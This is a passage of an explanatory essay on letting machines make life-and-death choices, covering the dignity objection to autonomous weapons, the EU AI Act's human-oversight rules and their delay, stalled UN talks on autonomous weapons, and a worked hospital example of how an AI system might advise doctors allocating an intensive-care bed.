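The dignity argument also applies to machines that never make mistakes. Christof Heyns, a law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that when an algorithm selects a person for death, that person becomes a mere target, with no human being to consider whether this life should end. The argument resembles the demand that an agent act for the right reasons, but it concerns what the victim is owed. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), an appeal for a treaty, reports that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have called such weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant".

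Critics often reply that a shell or a landmine does not grasp the value of life either, and that soldiers sometimes kill with contempt or without thinking. Someone at risk of being killed might also prefer a machine that was less likely to kill them by mistake. Defenders can answer that somebody decided to fire the shell and could have shown mercy, and that the indifference of landmines is a reason to object to them too. They can add that a soldier who kills with contempt could have grasped the value of the life he took, whereas a machine could not.

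This is a serious reason not to let machines select human targets, but it probably should not outweigh a large difference in the number of innocent people killed. The objection is much weaker outside war. A car that swerves to reduce the harm from a crash is designed to protect people, and a system that ranks patients for kidneys does not kill those who do not get one. Those patients may still feel that a formula has reduced them to a score. A doctor who listens to them and can correct errors in their records would address much of that complaint, even if a computer did the ranking.

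### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some in medicine. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act does not require a person to make each decision, so it could permit a machine to decide subject to a human veto. It does not apply to military systems.

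These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the *National Law Review*, an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and the later to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which can include medical devices. Until then, a hospital has to rely on other laws and its own standards.

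No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines them in a way that excludes a drone whose remote pilot chooses each target. The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but states have discussed specific rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report contained elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be binding.

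The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. But under the consensus rule, a single country can block an agreement. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia, and that the United States also wants more freedom to develop these weapons. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, which would still allow a ship's missile defences.

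### Choosing a role in one hospital

Suppose that a hospital has one free intensive-care bed at three in the morning and two patients who need it, a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia and a 44-year-old man with a severe infection. A doctor is on the ward, a consultant is available by phone, and both patients can safely wait half an hour. The hospital has an AI system that can read their records. Before giving it a role, the managers should have asked:

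- How long is there to decide? Half an hour is enough for two doctors to discuss the case, so speed is no reason to let the machine decide.
- Which parts are predictions and which are value judgements? Each patient's chance of survival, with and without the bed, is a prediction that the hospital can check against past cases. How much the man's extra years of life should count is a value judgement, which an ethics committee should settle openly in advance.
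- How does this version behave when the case changes? Testers should try altered versions of the hospital's own past records, and do so again after every update.
- Do the doctors catch its mistakes? The hospital can insert wrong estimates into training cases and measure how many the doctors catch and how many correct estimates they reject.
- Who will answer for the choice? The consultant should answer for the decision that night, and the managers for buying the system, testing it and giving staff enough time to question it.
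- What can the families challenge? They should know that the hospital used an AI system, hear the reasons from a doctor and be able to correct the facts. The woman's son may know that she recovered from worse pneumonia last year at another hospital.

If the answers are satisfactory, the system should advise the doctors by estimating each patient's chance of survival, without naming the patient who should get the bed. People tend to follow a recommendation even when it comes with no reasons, and an estimate leaves the doctors to apply the committee's policy themselves. The doctors should write down a provisional choice before they see the estimates, so that they and the hospital can tell how often the estimates change their choices and whether the new choices are better. If the training cases show that doctors do no better with the system than without it, the hospital should not use it. If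 a disaster brought in more patients than the doctors could assess in time, the hospital could let the system apply the committee's rule by itself, with a doctor reviewing each case as soon as one was free.
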